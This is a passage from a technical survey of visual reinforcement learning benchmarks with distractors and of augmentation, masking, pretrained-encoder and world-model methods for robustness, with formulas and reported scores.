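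**Camera.** A difficulty β between 0 and 1 sets how far the camera can move around the body, how far it can rise, how far it can roll about its viewing axis, and how much its distance can change:

maximum angle = β × 90°

minimum distance = (1 − 0.5β) × original distance

maximum distance = (1 + 1.5β) × original distance

The angle limit applies separately to sideways movement, height and roll. The camera turns to keep pointing at the robot if it is a tracking camera, and at the robot's starting position if it is not. An object's apparent size is roughly proportional to one over its distance, which gives the following ranges:

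| β | Maximum angle | Distance, relative to original | Approximate size of robot in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9° | 0.95 to 1.15 | 87% to 105% |
| 0.2 | 18° | 0.90 to 1.30 | 77% to 111% |
| 0.3 | 27° | 0.85 to 1.45 | 69% to 118% |
| 1.0 | 90° | 0.50 to 2.50 | 40% to 200% |

In dynamic mode, the camera follows a random walk in velocity. At each step the program adds a small random number to the velocity, and then adds the velocity to the position:

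vₙ = vₙ₋₁ + random change

cₙ = cₙ₋₁ + vₙ

The camera therefore tends to keep moving in the same direction, so it drifts instead of shaking. Limits on speed and position keep it within the range for the chosen difficulty. At β = 0.1, for example, the roll can change by at most 0.36° per step, so the camera needs at least 25 steps to tilt from level to its 9° limit. Both limits grow in proportion to β, so at a higher β the camera moves further and faster, but a full tilt still takes at least 25 steps.

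**Colours.** For every body in the simulation, the program draws new red, green and blue values uniformly from within β of the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, a channel with an original value of 0.5 can start anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. In dynamic mode, each value then takes random steps with a standard deviation of 0.03β but stays within β of the original. Without this limit, a channel would typically drift by about 0.3β in 100 steps.

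The background images come from DAVIS 2017, a dataset built for research on separating objects from their surroundings in video. At the start of each episode, the program picks a random frame from a random video and projects it onto the skybox. In dynamic mode, the video plays forwards or backwards and reverses direction when it reaches either end, so there are no sudden cuts even if the clip is much shorter than the episode.

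The floor would often hide the skybox, so Stone and colleagues adjusted its opacity by task:

- In Walker and Cheetah, where the floor matters and is small in the image, it is fully opaque.
- In Reacher, it is fully transparent. The camera looks down from above, so an opaque floor would cover the video.
- In the other tasks, it has an opacity of 0.3, so the video shows through it.

Walker Walk in this suite is therefore closer to video_easy than to video_hard as far as the background is concerned.

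### Easy, medium and hard

To make scores comparable, Stone and colleagues defined two tiers that combine all three distractors. The easy tier sets the camera and colour difficulties to 0.1 and uses 4 background videos, while the medium tier sets both to 0.2 and uses 8. Each tier has a static and a dynamic version. They chose these values by experiment so that methods available at the time could still learn something, and the labels "easy" and "medium" reflect what those methods could do.

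The code that Google Research released defines a hard tier, but the paper reports no results for it, so "hard" scores on this suite in other papers have no reference results from the original study. The hard tier sets the camera and colour difficulties to 0.3, which allows angles of up to 27°. The other tiers limit the number of videos, but the hard tier sets this number to None, which presumably makes every video in the supplied folder available. That would be 60 videos with the DAVIS training set.

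The number of videos can also mislead, because the program takes the first 4 or 8 videos in the DAVIS training set, and Stone and colleagues describe no separate test videos for these two tiers. They examined new backgrounds in another experiment, where they trained with up to 60 videos and tested on 30 from the DAVIS test split. They also ran an experiment in which they trained without distractors and then introduced one type at a time. Because the suite supports several protocols, its name alone doesn't specify what a score measures.

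### Variants from 2026

Newer benchmarks change the order of the video frames, the quality of the image or the range of distractors.

*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Visual Degraded Control Suite (VDCS), which degrades the finished image instead of replacing the background. It has eight DMControl tasks and seven degradations: rain, snow, haze, motion blur, random pixel noise, low light and JPEG compression. Each degradation has a base severity between 0 and 1. At the base settings, low light reduces brightness to 44% of the original and adds noise, while motion blur smears each point over 12 pixels in a frame 64 pixels wide.

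After each action, the program keeps the current degradation type with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches to one of the other six at random. A type therefore lasts 5 actions on average, and a 500-action episode contains about 100 switches. Severity starts within about 10% of the base value and drifts in small random steps until the next switch. Each episode uses a fixed seed, so every method gets the same sequence.

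These degradations test a different ability than most background distractors do. A video behind the walker leaves its legs visible, but heavy blur or a streak of rain can hide part of a leg. As with occlusion, the pose may be impossible to recover from that image alone, though earlier frames may help. VDCS applies the degradations only at test time, but Fang and colleagues' repair network trains on clean and degraded versions of the same frames, made with the same seven operations, so the test is harder for a policy that has seen only clean images.

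*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2026) compares two kinds of video background on six DMControl tasks. In the sequential test, the frames play in order. In the random-frame test, the background jumps to an unrelated frame at each step. The policies train and act with these backgrounds present, so both tests count as distracted training.

Frame order matters for a world model, which learns to predict future representations and rewards. Rakelly and colleagues compared training objectives and showed that an objective that rewards prediction encourages a model to keep information about a video that plays in order, but not about noise that is independent at each step. Random frames look more chaotic but may be easier for such a method to discard.

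Zhang and colleagues trained for 3 million environment steps with sequential video and 1 million with random frames. Methods compared within either test therefore had equal training time, but a difference between one method's scores on the two tests could come from training time, frame order or both.

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) returns to training without distractors. It tests on seven types of distraction, whereas most earlier work used only background colour and video. The new types include changes in lighting and camera position. The protocol comes from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for visual generalisation, and the six DMControl tasks are Walker Walk, Walker Stand, Finger Spin, Cheetah Run, Reacher Easy and Cartpole Swingup.

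The main score averages over all tasks, distraction types and difficulty levels. Methods that cope with many kinds of change score well, but a method can also raise its average by doing very well under mild lighting changes while still failing when the camera moves. The score isn't comparable with an average over DMControl-GB, which has different tasks and fewer types of distractor.

### The benchmarks compared

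| Benchmark | What varies | Images | Training and test | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelMuJoCo | Floor | 840 driving videos, in grayscale | Distracted training; same videos at test | 4, from OpenAI Gym |
| DMC Remastered | Floor, background, colours, camera, light | 300+ textures, 100+ photographs | Clean training; 100 new visual seeds at test | 24 in 10 domains |
| DMControl-GB | Colours or background | Natural videos for two of the four tests | Clean training; new colours or videos at test | 5 |
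| Distracting Control Suite, easy and medium | Camera, colours and background together | First 4 or 8 DAVIS videos | Distracted training; no separate test videos | 6 |
| VDCS | Quality of the whole image | None; seven image operations | Degradations at test only | 8 |
| STARWM tests | Background, in sequence or as random frames | Videos | Distracted training | 6 |
| VIGOR tests | Seven types, including background, light and camera | Scenes from the RL-ViGen protocol | Clean training; new distractions at test | 6 |

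DMControl scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when the task has the same name. They look comparable because returns always lie between 0 and 1,000.

The amount of training is often confusing because most of these programs repeat each chosen action for several simulator steps, and a paper's step count can refer to either actions or simulator steps. Grigsby and Qi count each action as one training step. Their 250,000 training steps on Walker Walk, with each action repeated twice, amount to 500,000 simulator steps. Stone and colleagues also repeat each action twice on this task and report 500,000 environment steps, which is the same amount if they count simulator steps. Hansen and Wang list 500,000 training steps and repeat each action four times. If they also count actions, their policies trained for 2 million simulator steps, four times as many as in the other two studies.

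The fewer background videos there are, the more thoroughly a policy can memorise them. With episodes of 1,000 steps, 500,000 environment steps make 500 episodes. With 4 videos, each appears in about 125 episodes, and the encoder can learn to handle those particular scenes. With 60 videos, each appears in about 8. A larger set makes training harder but trains the policy more strongly to ignore backgrounds in general.

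For the same reason, it matters whether the test videos are new. A method trained only on the original scene can't have memorised the test backgrounds, as long as no part of it has seen the test distractors. Fang and colleagues also report DMControl-GB scores, but they train their repair network on frames with DMControl-GB's distractions, so their scores don't measure the same thing as those of a method trained only on the original scene, even if the individual test videos were new.

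A method that does well against grayscale distractor video may only have learned to pick out coloured pixels, so its score doesn't predict how well it will do against colour video.

The same label can refer to different experiments. In DMControl-GB, video_hard means that the agent trains without distractors and is then tested with a video filling the whole background. *STARWM* uses "Video Hard" for backgrounds that also appear in training. A method could therefore score well on one and poorly on the other.

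## Trained on a clean scene: the drop in score and data augmentation

A policy trained only on the original DMControl scene can lose half its return when a faint photograph appears in the sky. Stone and colleagues measured how much change this takes. They trained policies on six tasks for 500,000 environment steps without distractors, with five runs per task. Then they added one type of distractor at a time, at strengths from 0 to 1, with backgrounds from 60 videos. Some of the policies used SAC. The others used QT-Opt, which has a critic but no actor and searches for the action that the critic rates highest. The best versions of both trained on randomly cropped images and averaged between 801 and 836 on the clean scene. They lost half of that at the following strengths:

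| Distractor | Strength at half score | What the strength means |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.2 | Angles up to 18°, distance 0.9 to 1.3 times the original |
| Colour | 0.6 | Each colour channel up to 0.6 from its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Background | Below 0.1 | A blend of more than 90% original sky and less than 10% video |

On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a 10% blend changes a pixel by at most 25 levels, while a colour strength of 0.6 can change it by 153. The smaller change does more harm, probably because convolutional filters respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. Recolouring a leg leaves its outline in place, but a photograph adds edges all over the sky. Stone and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found no apparent difference in effect between distractors that moved during an episode and those that stayed still.

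These are averages over six tasks, so they don't show whether every policy got somewhat worse or a few collapsed. Grigsby and Qi give results by task on DMC Remastered, again after training on the original scene. They compared random cropping alone with cropping plus an augmentation that alters colours. This was either colour jitter, which shifts the palette at random, or random convolution, explained below.

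| What changes at test | Walker Walk, crop | Walker Walk, crop + jitter | Ball in Cup, crop | Ball in Cup, crop + convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 919 | 925 | 935 | 949 |
| Light | 830 | 905 | 919 | 948 |
| Camera | 518 | 460 | 873 | 865 |
| Body colour | 551 | 853 | 261 | 938 |
| Floor | 31 | 535 | 147 | 933 |
| Background | 106 | 240 | 119 | 582 |
| Everything | 28 | 72 | 103 | 411 |

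In Walker Walk, a return of 28 is far below the 167 for standing still, so the walker must have fallen over. A new floor lowers the return in this task even more than a new background does, perhaps because the policy also uses the floor to judge its speed.

Grigsby and Qi conclude that all the methods adapt well to new lighting, but on Cheetah Run the return with cropping alone fell from 713 to 322.

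### Random cropping

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAD, which changes the images the learning algorithm trains on but not the algorithm itself. For DMControl, RAD renders frames at 100 × 100 pixels and cuts out a random 84 × 84 patch. The patch can take 17 positions in each direction, so every frame has 289 possible crops. RAD applies the same crop to all the frames in a stack, which preserves the apparent motion between them.

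DrQ does nearly the same thing. It pads an 84 × 84 frame by four pixels on each side and crops it back to size, which gives 81 versions. It can also average the critic's target over K crops of the next image x′. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the target is

y = r + γ × (1/K) × [Q(crop₁(x′), a′) + … + Q(crop_K(x′), a′)]

where r is the reward and a′ the next action. Averaging makes the target less noisy but costs more computation. Stone and colleagues found that the simpler RAD version generally did as well or better.

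Cropping made learning much faster. After 500,000 environment steps on Walker Walk, Laskin and colleagues report a return of 42 for SAC from pixels, 918 with RAD and 948 for SAC from the exact state. The encoder learns from a limited number of frames and a weak signal, so it can easily memorise the frames. Cropping gives each frame many versions with the same correct value, which pushes the encoder to recognise the body wherever it appears in the image.

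But a crop doesn't change what the background looks like. A plain blue sky looks the same after a shift of four pixels, so cropping doesn't solve the problem in the earlier example of the single neuron and the wall. Laskin and colleagues published attention maps in which random cropping made the encoder focus on the walker's body and ignore the rest of the scene. Those maps only cover the training scene, though, and the policies that Stone and colleagues trained with cropping still failed when a faint video appeared. Laskin and colleagues say that DMControl can't measure generalisation because it tests policies in the same environments they were trained in, so they measured it on a set of video games instead.

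Cropping helps with small camera movements, which shift the image in a similar way. On Walker Walk, a method that learns by reconstruction and uses no crops fell from 644 to 146 when Grigsby and Qi moved the camera, while CURL, which uses crops, fell only from 623 to 533. The benefit may depend on where the body is in the frame, since *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that cropping can do worse when the agent is off-centre. The paper adds that researchers still need to understand better why particular augmentations work.

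### Random convolution and random overlay

An augmentation has to change the scene's appearance to prepare the encoder for new scenes. *Network Randomization* (2019) introduced random convolution, which passes the image through a convolutional layer with random weights. If the filter covers a single pixel, the layer mixes red, green and blue in random proportions that are the same across the image. A blue sky might turn orange and an orange leg green, but two pixels that matched before still match. Wider filters also alter fine texture, but neither kind adds a new object to the scene.

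Random overlay does add objects. Hansen and Wang introduced it together with SODA. It blends the training image o with an unrelated photograph ε:

o′ = (1 − α) × o + α × ε

They set α to 0.5 and took the photographs from Places, a dataset of 1.8 million scenes. Suppose a pixel on the walker's leg has red, green and blue values of (200, 120, 40), and the photograph has (60, 140, 220) at the same spot. The blend is (130, 130, 130), so the orange leg turns grey. A sky pixel beside the leg with values of (40, 60, 100), blended with the same photograph colour, becomes (50, 100, 160). The difference between leg and sky falls by half, from (160, 60, −60) to (80, 30, −30). The leg's outline therefore remains, at half its original contrast, among edges from the photograph that are also at half contrast. An encoder that found the leg by its colour now has to use its shape or movement.

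### Why strong augmentation disrupts the critic

In image classification, altered images usually just make the training set larger. They can cause much more trouble in reinforcement learning, because the critic learns from targets that it partly computes itself. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) identified two problems.

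One problem is noise in the targets. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic estimates the value of the next image at 50. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the program alters the next image first, the critic might estimate 40 for one version and 58 for another, which gives targets of 40.6 and 58.4 for the same event. The critic then trains on these targets, and its new estimates are used to compute later ones. When Hansen and colleagues altered the input to fully trained DrQ agents, random convolution and overlay changed the estimated values a lot, and even the small shifts used in training changed them slightly.

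Altered images can also dominate training. If the critic is off by 15 on an altered image and by 1 on the original, the altered image contributes 225 times as much to the squared error. The critic's estimates can then get worse for the original scene too, where the policy still has to learn the task.

### SODA and SVEA

SODA keeps the altered images out of reinforcement learning altogether. The actor and critic train only on ordinary images (with a small random crop). Between these updates, the encoder trains on a separate consistency task:

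1. An altered image passes through the encoder and two small extra networks, which produce a vector ẑ.
2. The unaltered image passes through a slow-moving copy of the encoder and of the first extra network, which produces a vector z\*.
3. The program scales both vectors to length 1 and adjusts the encoder and the extra networks to reduce the squared distance between them.

L_SODA = ‖ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z\*/‖z\*‖‖²

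For vectors of length 1, the loss equals 2 − 2 cos(angle), so it is 0 when they point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite directions. An encoder that gave the same output for every input could also reach zero. Hansen and Wang argue that this doesn't happen because the same encoder must also provide the critic with information about the task. The loss compares vectors only after they have passed through the extra networks, so the encoder's output could still contain information about the photograph that those networks remove. The policy would then still receive that information.

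SVEA, the method of Hansen and colleagues, puts altered images into the critic's loss but not into its targets. With x for the original image and x̃ for the altered one, the loss is

L_SVEA = ½ × [Q(x, a) − y]² + ½ × [Q(x̃, a) − y]²

where y comes from the unaltered next image. The same event therefore no longer gets a different target for every photograph, and half of the critic's training images are always ordinary ones. The actor trains only on unaltered images and is supposed to gain robustness from the encoder it shares with the critic.

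Hansen and colleagues tested six augmentations on five tasks, and SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of the 30 combinations. On Walker Walk with random convolution, SVEA scored 833 on the clean scene and 760 with random colours. Augmenting the targets as well changed these scores to 872 and 605, while removing the half of the loss computed on unaltered images changed them to 596 and 569. Training on unaltered images seems to have mattered most for learning the task, and keeping the targets unaltered seems to have mattered most for coping with new colours. The scores are averages of five runs with standard deviations often above 100, so the smaller differences may not be real.

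### The original DMControl-GB scores

The table shows the published returns averaged over the five tasks of DMControl-GB. The results date from 2020 and 2021, and later methods have scored higher.

| Method | Augmentation | color_hard | video_easy | video_hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Crop | 568 | 521 | 106 |
| DrQ | Shift | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| SODA | Convolution | 850 | 583 | – |
| SODA | Overlay | 826 | 810 | 442 |
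| SVEA | Convolution | 895 | 687 | – |
| SVEA | Overlay | 889 | 848 | 468 |

With strong augmentation, policies handled new colours and a new sky fairly well, but they still lost about half their score when a video also covered the floor. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from studies like these that generalisation on this benchmark requires strong augmentation.

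Overlaying photographs on the training images produced about three quarters of SODA's gain over cropping alone on video_easy. Cropping alone averaged 521 and SODA 810. When Hansen and Wang trained SAC directly on the overlaid images, with no special protection for the critic, it averaged 743. The learning method mattered far more with random convolution. SAC trained directly on convolved images averaged 277, well below cropping alone, while SODA reached 583.

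Strong augmentation doesn't generally improve scores on the original scene. *MaDi* (2023) reran several methods for 500,000 steps and found that DrQ did best there overall. Its SODA runs scored 230 on the clean version of Cartpole Swingup, with a standard error of 142, whereas Hansen and Wang had reported 758 for SODA on the same task with a video in the background. Results for SODA evidently vary a lot between implementations or runs.

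The drop in score also depends on the type of encoder. Hansen and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoder with a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With this encoder, DrQ scored 94 on Walker Walk with random colours, down from 520 with the convolutional one, while SVEA scored 877. The more flexible encoder overfitted badly to the clean scene unless it trained on altered images.

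### Photographs in training, videos at test

Papers usually call these results zero-shot generalisation, meaning that the policy gets no practice in the test scenes. The photographs in Places are not the test videos, but both show natural scenes, so overlay trains the encoder to ignore the kind of background used in the test. The resemblance may be especially close on video_hard, because its backgrounds come from RealEstate10K, a collection of house-tour videos, and Places includes many photographs of rooms. Training with overlay is therefore closer to distracted training with held-out backgrounds than the phrase "trained on a clean scene" suggests.

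Overlay's photograph is half transparent and covers the robot as well as the background, while the test video is opaque, moves, and stays behind the robot. If all the frames in a stack get the same photograph, subtracting one frame from the next cancels it and leaves only the robot's movement, at half strength. Subtraction would not remove a moving video, so an encoder that relied on it would do well in training and badly at test.

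Replacing convolution with overlay raised SODA's average on video_easy by 227 points and SVEA's by 161, but slightly lowered both on color_hard. This fits the idea that overlay works because it resembles the test. Hansen and Wang suggest instead that convolution covers fewer kinds of variation, such as changes in texture and local colour.

Several results favour their view, at least in part:

- **Overlay helps with colours.** SODA with overlay averaged 826 on color_hard, although, as Hansen and Wang point out, blended photographs look very little like a recoloured scene.
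- **Convolution helps with photographs.** In the Ball in Cup results above, random convolution raised the return against landscape photographs from 119 to 582. These agents had never seen a photograph in training.
- **Convolution can fail on colours.** Hansen and Wang also trained a simulated robot arm to push a cube and tested it with random colours, along with changes in camera, lighting and texture. SODA scored 18.0 with overlay and 1.4 with convolution. Plain SAC scored 7.2.

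Making the training images resemble the test images is also not sufficient. Hansen and Wang trained one version of SAC directly on the random colours used in the test. It either failed to solve the tasks or converged to a mediocre policy, because the varied images made learning too hard.

A direct test would replace the photographs with equally varied images that don't look natural, such as scrambled photographs or computer-generated patterns, and keep the test videos the same. If the score barely changed, variety would be the better explanation. Hansen and Wang used Places throughout and did not run this comparison, and the question still seems open. Until someone answers it, a high video score for a method trained with overlay shows that the encoder ignores new natural scenes, but it is weaker evidence that the encoder would ignore other kinds of backgrounds.

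The same uncertainty affects later work that keeps this approach. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) uses overlay with the same 1.8 million scenes to train a world model. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) combines several augmentations to reduce what it calls generalisation bias from relying on only one. Combining them widens the range of changes the encoder is trained on, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle a change outside that range.

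### Rotations, shifts and the actor

Moving or rotating the camera exposes a weakness in SVEA. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) points out that SVEA never trains its actor on altered images, which works only if the encoder gives the same output for altered and unaltered images. A convolutional encoder can learn to ignore colour, but when the image rotates, its grid of features rotates too, and the actor receives input it has never trained on. Even with colour changes, the critic's later layers may learn to cancel the disturbance instead of the encoder, and then the actor gains nothing.

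Their method, SADA, also trains the actor on altered images. The actor picks an action from the altered image x̃, and the critic judges that action from the original x:

L_actor = −Q(x, π(x̃))

The critic's loss mixes altered and unaltered images and keeps the targets unaltered, as in SVEA. The actor trains on rotated images, but the critic does not have to evaluate its actions from a rotated view. To test this, Almuzairee and colleagues extended DMControl-GB with rotated and shifted scenes. Earlier methods largely failed on these scenes, and SADA was much more robust. However, SADA had trained with random rotations and shifts, so its training resembled the test even more directly than overlay training resembles the video tests.

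Augmenting the actor's images can also make a policy fail almost completely. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) studied vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that control a robot from images and a written instruction. They trained two of these models further on simulated tabletop tasks and tested them under five kinds of visual change. One model, π0.5, averaged 73.9% success under these changes without augmentation, 81.7% when only the critic received overlaid images, and 0.1% when the actor received them too.

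This doesn't contradict the DMControl result, because the training set-up was very different. Grooten and Vanschoren used PPO, an algorithm that discards updates that would change the policy too much. They suspect that the altered images led to so many bad actions that PPO discarded too many updates. They also froze the pretrained image encoder, so the augmentation could not make its features more robust, which is its purpose in SVEA. The augmentation could help the actor only by improving the critic's estimates of which actions had gone well.

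The best augmentation also depended heavily on the test. Overlay helped most with sensor noise, where it raised π0.5's success rate from 40.7% to 67.8%. Random shifts gave the other model, GR00T N1.5, its largest gain when the camera moved, from 39.4% to 58.8%. Overlay lowered GR00T's score on that test from 39.4% to 34.0%. Combining the two was worse than using the better one alone.

The strength of the overlay, α, mattered less than its type. With π0.5, every setting of α from 0.1 to 0.9 beat no augmentation, and 0.5 did best. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact best value is uncertain.

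A blend can also vary across the image. *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026) uses a learned mask to keep more of the original image in regions that matter for a robot's task and less elsewhere. This makes the altered image look more like a robot in front of a new background. The mask is coarse and sometimes wrong, and more extreme blending can make the policy worse, so the method keeps between 30% and 80% of every original pixel.

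Grooten and Vanschoren recommend identifying the type of change the model handles worst and choosing an augmentation that alters the same property. This is practical when the conditions a robot will face are known. But it uses knowledge of the test conditions to design the training, so a good score on them is weaker evidence that the model will handle unforeseen ones.

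## Trained on a clean scene: masks, pretrained encoders and world models

Strong augmentation changes the training images, but the encoder still receives every pixel and has to learn which ones to ignore. Later methods try to make this easier. Some mask the background or repair the image before the policy receives it. Others start from a network trained on real photographs, or train a world model to make the same predictions whatever the background. Nearly all of them also use strong augmentation, and a few use segmentation labels or data from the test scene, which makes their scores hard to compare.

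### Masks learned from reward

*MaDi* adds a small network, the Masker, in front of the encoder. For every pixel, the Masker outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the pixel by that number:

encoder input = image × Masker(image)

The Masker has three convolutional layers and about 10,000 weights, or 0.2% of the whole agent. The critic's error trains both the Masker and the encoder, and the Masker has no labels or loss of its own.

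If the mask hides a leg, the critic can't estimate the return accurately, so training uncovers the leg to reduce the error. A sky pixel has no bearing on the return, but augmentation changes its value each time the same stored frame is sampled. Suppose the pixel is 60 in one copy and 140 in another. Without a mask, the encoder receives inputs that differ by 80 for two images that should get the same return estimate. A mask value of 0.05 cuts the difference to 4, which makes the critic's task easier. MaDi therefore depends on augmentation, because the sky never varies in the unaltered scene and leaving it visible doesn't increase the critic's error.

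*MaDi* defines a pixel as a distraction if changing that pixel alone never changes the optimal policy or the optimal value of an action, and infers that masking such pixels is safe. This is true of one pixel at a time but not of many together. Changing any single pixel of a walker's leg rarely matters, because its neighbours still show where the leg is, so most leg pixels would count as distractions, and masking them all would hide the leg. The algorithm avoids this problem because the critic's error depends on the whole mask.

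SGQN, an earlier method, also looks for the pixels that matter but doesn't mask the others in the policy's input. As *MaDi* describes it, SGQN computes how sensitive the critic's output is to each input pixel and keeps the 2% to 5% with the largest effect (about 140 to 350 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame). An extra network then learns to predict this selection from the encoder's output, which pushes the encoder to represent those pixels. Because the selection depends on the critic, it will include the robot's shadow if the critic relies on that shadow.

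### Separate models for foreground and background

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Focus On What Matters*, divide the image between two models. In their method, SMG, a foreground encoder and a background encoder each produce a representation, and the actor and critic receive only the foreground one. A foreground decoder outputs an image F and a mask M, and a background decoder outputs an image B. Together they have to rebuild the frame:

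rebuilt frame = F × M + B × (1 − M)

This formula doesn't determine the split, because the foreground model could rebuild everything with a mask of 1 everywhere. SMG adds several losses to prevent this:

- **Mask size:** a penalty of (average of M − ρ)², where ρ is a preset share of the image.
- **Background:** the program uses M to cut out the robot and paste it onto a random picture, and the background model has to recover the picture.
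- **Action:** a small network has to infer the robot's action from two successive foreground representations.
- **Consistency:** for an altered image, the foreground model has to cut out the same area, and the critic has to give the same value, as for the original.

An encoder trained only on the action loss could drop a target that the robot cannot move, as in the earlier robot hand example. SMG also trains the foreground encoder on the critic's error, which encourages the encoder to keep the target.

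Zhang and colleagues removed these losses one at a time and tested on video_hard, where the video also covers the floor. The full method averaged 749 over five tasks. Without the requirement that the critic give consistent values, it averaged 331, below the 426 they measured for SVEA. Removing any of the other losses they tested lowered the score by 15% to 30%. The consistency requirement is therefore the most important component, and separating the image into two parts isn't enough without it. It is also the component closest to SVEA, which trains the critic on altered images too.

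SMG's cut-and-paste images also look a lot like video_hard, as Zhang and colleagues intended. Unlike random overlay, SMG puts an opaque picture behind the robot, much as the test does with a video. Removing the background loss cut the return on Finger Spin from 910 to 412 but hardly changed it on Cartpole Swingup. Removing it changes both the representation and the quality of the pasted images, so the result doesn't show how much of SMG's score comes from practice on near-copies of the test.

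SMG also did well when the test changed colours and textures instead of adding videos. In a task where a robot arm puts a peg in a box, it scored an average of 234 across the training scene and five altered ones, compared with 116 for the best baseline. The baselines trained with random convolution, while SMG used overlay and its own pasted images. Zhang and colleagues expect SMG to do worse in scenes with many relevant objects, such as a street full of pedestrians, because an accurate mask is harder to learn there.

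### A frozen encoder trained on ImageNet

*Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) presents PIE-G, a method whose encoder is ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs. PIE-G freezes the encoder's weights and trains only a fully connected layer, the actor and the critic on the control task.

Yuan and colleagues use the output of the network's second layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and simple textures, which matter as much for reading a walker's pose as for recognising a dog in a photograph. Later layers are more specialised for telling ImageNet's categories apart. They found that early layers generalised better and that continuing to update the network's batch normalisation also helped. Batch normalisation subtracts a running mean from each feature and divides the result by a running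 standard deviation. ImageNet photographs and DMControl frames have different averages, so without updates the features would be badly scaled for DMControl.

To compare encoders, Yuan and colleagues put the same walker pose in front of two backgrounds and measured the difference between the resulting features. The average difference was 51% smaller with PIE-G than with SVEA. This difference is similar to ϱ, the distance between clean and distracted representations in Lyu and colleagues' bound, but they measured it on only one example.

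PIE-G's advantage was largest on video_hard, where the video covered the floor. It scored 762 on Finger Spin and 600 on Walker Walk, compared with 335 and 377 for SVEA. On video_easy, SVEA scored higher on Cartpole Swingup, 782 to 587, and the two were close on Walker Stand and Finger Spin. PIE-G scored only 154 on Cheetah Run with video_hard, so the ImageNet encoder doesn't make up for everything the policy has to learn.

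PIE-G also trains its actor and critic with strong augmentation. The gradients stop before the encoder, so the augmentation can't damage the ImageNet features, but it does prepare the layers above for unfamiliar inputs. PIE-G's gains over DrQ-v2, the algorithm it builds on, therefore come from both the pretrained encoder and the augmentation.

### Adapting to the test scene

PAD keeps training the encoder after deployment. It adds a network to SAC that predicts each of the robot's actions from the images before and after that action. The correct answer is the action the robot took, which is already recorded, so training can continue in a new scene without a reward.

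The adaptation has two weaknesses. The robot has to act before the encoder has adapted, so if a walker falls over immediately, the encoder has to adapt using images of a fallen walker. Predicting actions also doesn't ensure that the encoder keeps everything the task needs. PAD performs poorly on video_hard, with a return below 100 on Walker Walk in both *Dream to Generalize* and the comparison by Fang and colleagues.

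FTR (Focus-Then-Reuse) adapts much less of the system. It uses a segmentation model to outline objects, passes the relevant ones to an existing policy, and adapts its choice of objects over 200,000 steps in the test environment. Fang and colleagues report average scores on video_hard of 762 for FTR and 183 for PAD.

### Cleaning the image before the policy receives it

ACO-MoE, the method of Fang and colleagues, repairs each image with a separate network and leaves the policy unchanged. The repair network has a shared encoder and nine sets of decoders, called experts, and a small router chooses one expert for each frame. The expert outputs a repaired image R and a mask M. The program then puts the repaired robot on a black background:

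policy input = R × M + black × (1 − M)

Training requires pairs of frames that show the same physical state with and without distractions, which a simulator can easily produce. Each clean frame also needs a correct mask. To make the masks, Fang and colleagues give the task's name and three frames to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that accepts images. Claude proposes descriptions such as "orange stick figure", and SAM 3.1, a segmentation model, marks the pixels that match them. Claude then checks some of the masks and revises its descriptions.

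The repair network's training loss gives equal weight to three differences: between R and the clean frame, between M and the SAM mask, and between the final image and the clean robot on a black background. DreamerV3, a world-model algorithm, trains the policy for a million steps on clean images with the background already removed. Neither SAM nor the language model runs at test time.

On video_hard, most of the benefit comes from the mask. Fang and colleagues removed parts of the method while keeping the same kind of controller. Removing the loss for the repaired colours lowered the average return by 10.5%, removing the mask loss lowered it by 57.4%, and removing all cleaning lowered it by 62.9%. This makes sense because video_hard leaves the robot's pixels intact, so there is little to repair once the background is gone.

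Repair matters more when the distraction damages the robot's image. On VDCS, a benchmark with rain, blur and noise, ACO-MoE raised DreamerV3's average return from 562 to 730, compared with 769 on clean images. It also helped with distortions outside its training set. Across six of these, the average return ranged from 536 for an out-of-focus camera to 744 for a type of sensor noise.

### World models that ignore the background

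With a world model, an unfamiliar background can cause errors both in the current representation and in the predictions that follow from it.

*Dream to Generalize* introduced Dr. G, which builds on Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3. Dreamer learns partly by reconstructing images, which encourages it to represent the background. Dr. G replaces reconstruction with contrastive learning, in which the model has to pick out a matching pair from a batch. It encodes one slightly shifted copy of each frame and one copy with a photograph blended in. For each shifted copy, the loss is

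loss = −log [ exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + sum of exp(s) over the other frames) ]

where s₊ is the similarity between the two copies of the same frame, and s is the similarity to the altered copy of another frame. In a batch of 50, a model that found all pairs equally similar would have a loss of log 50, or about 3.9. If the correct pair scored 10 points above every other, the loss would be about 0.002. The photograph doesn't help to find the match, because the shifted copy doesn't contain it, so the encoder has to use the original scene.

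A second contrastive loss matches the representation that the world model predicts with the one that the encoder produces from the altered frame. This loss serves the same purpose as reconstruction in Dreamer, and Dr. G performed very poorly without it. Dr. G also learns to infer each action from successive predicted representations.

The second loss could reintroduce some background information. The current frame is also blended with a photograph, and if that photograph stayed the same throughout a sequence, its features would help identify the correct match. Using a new photograph at every step would remove this shortcut.

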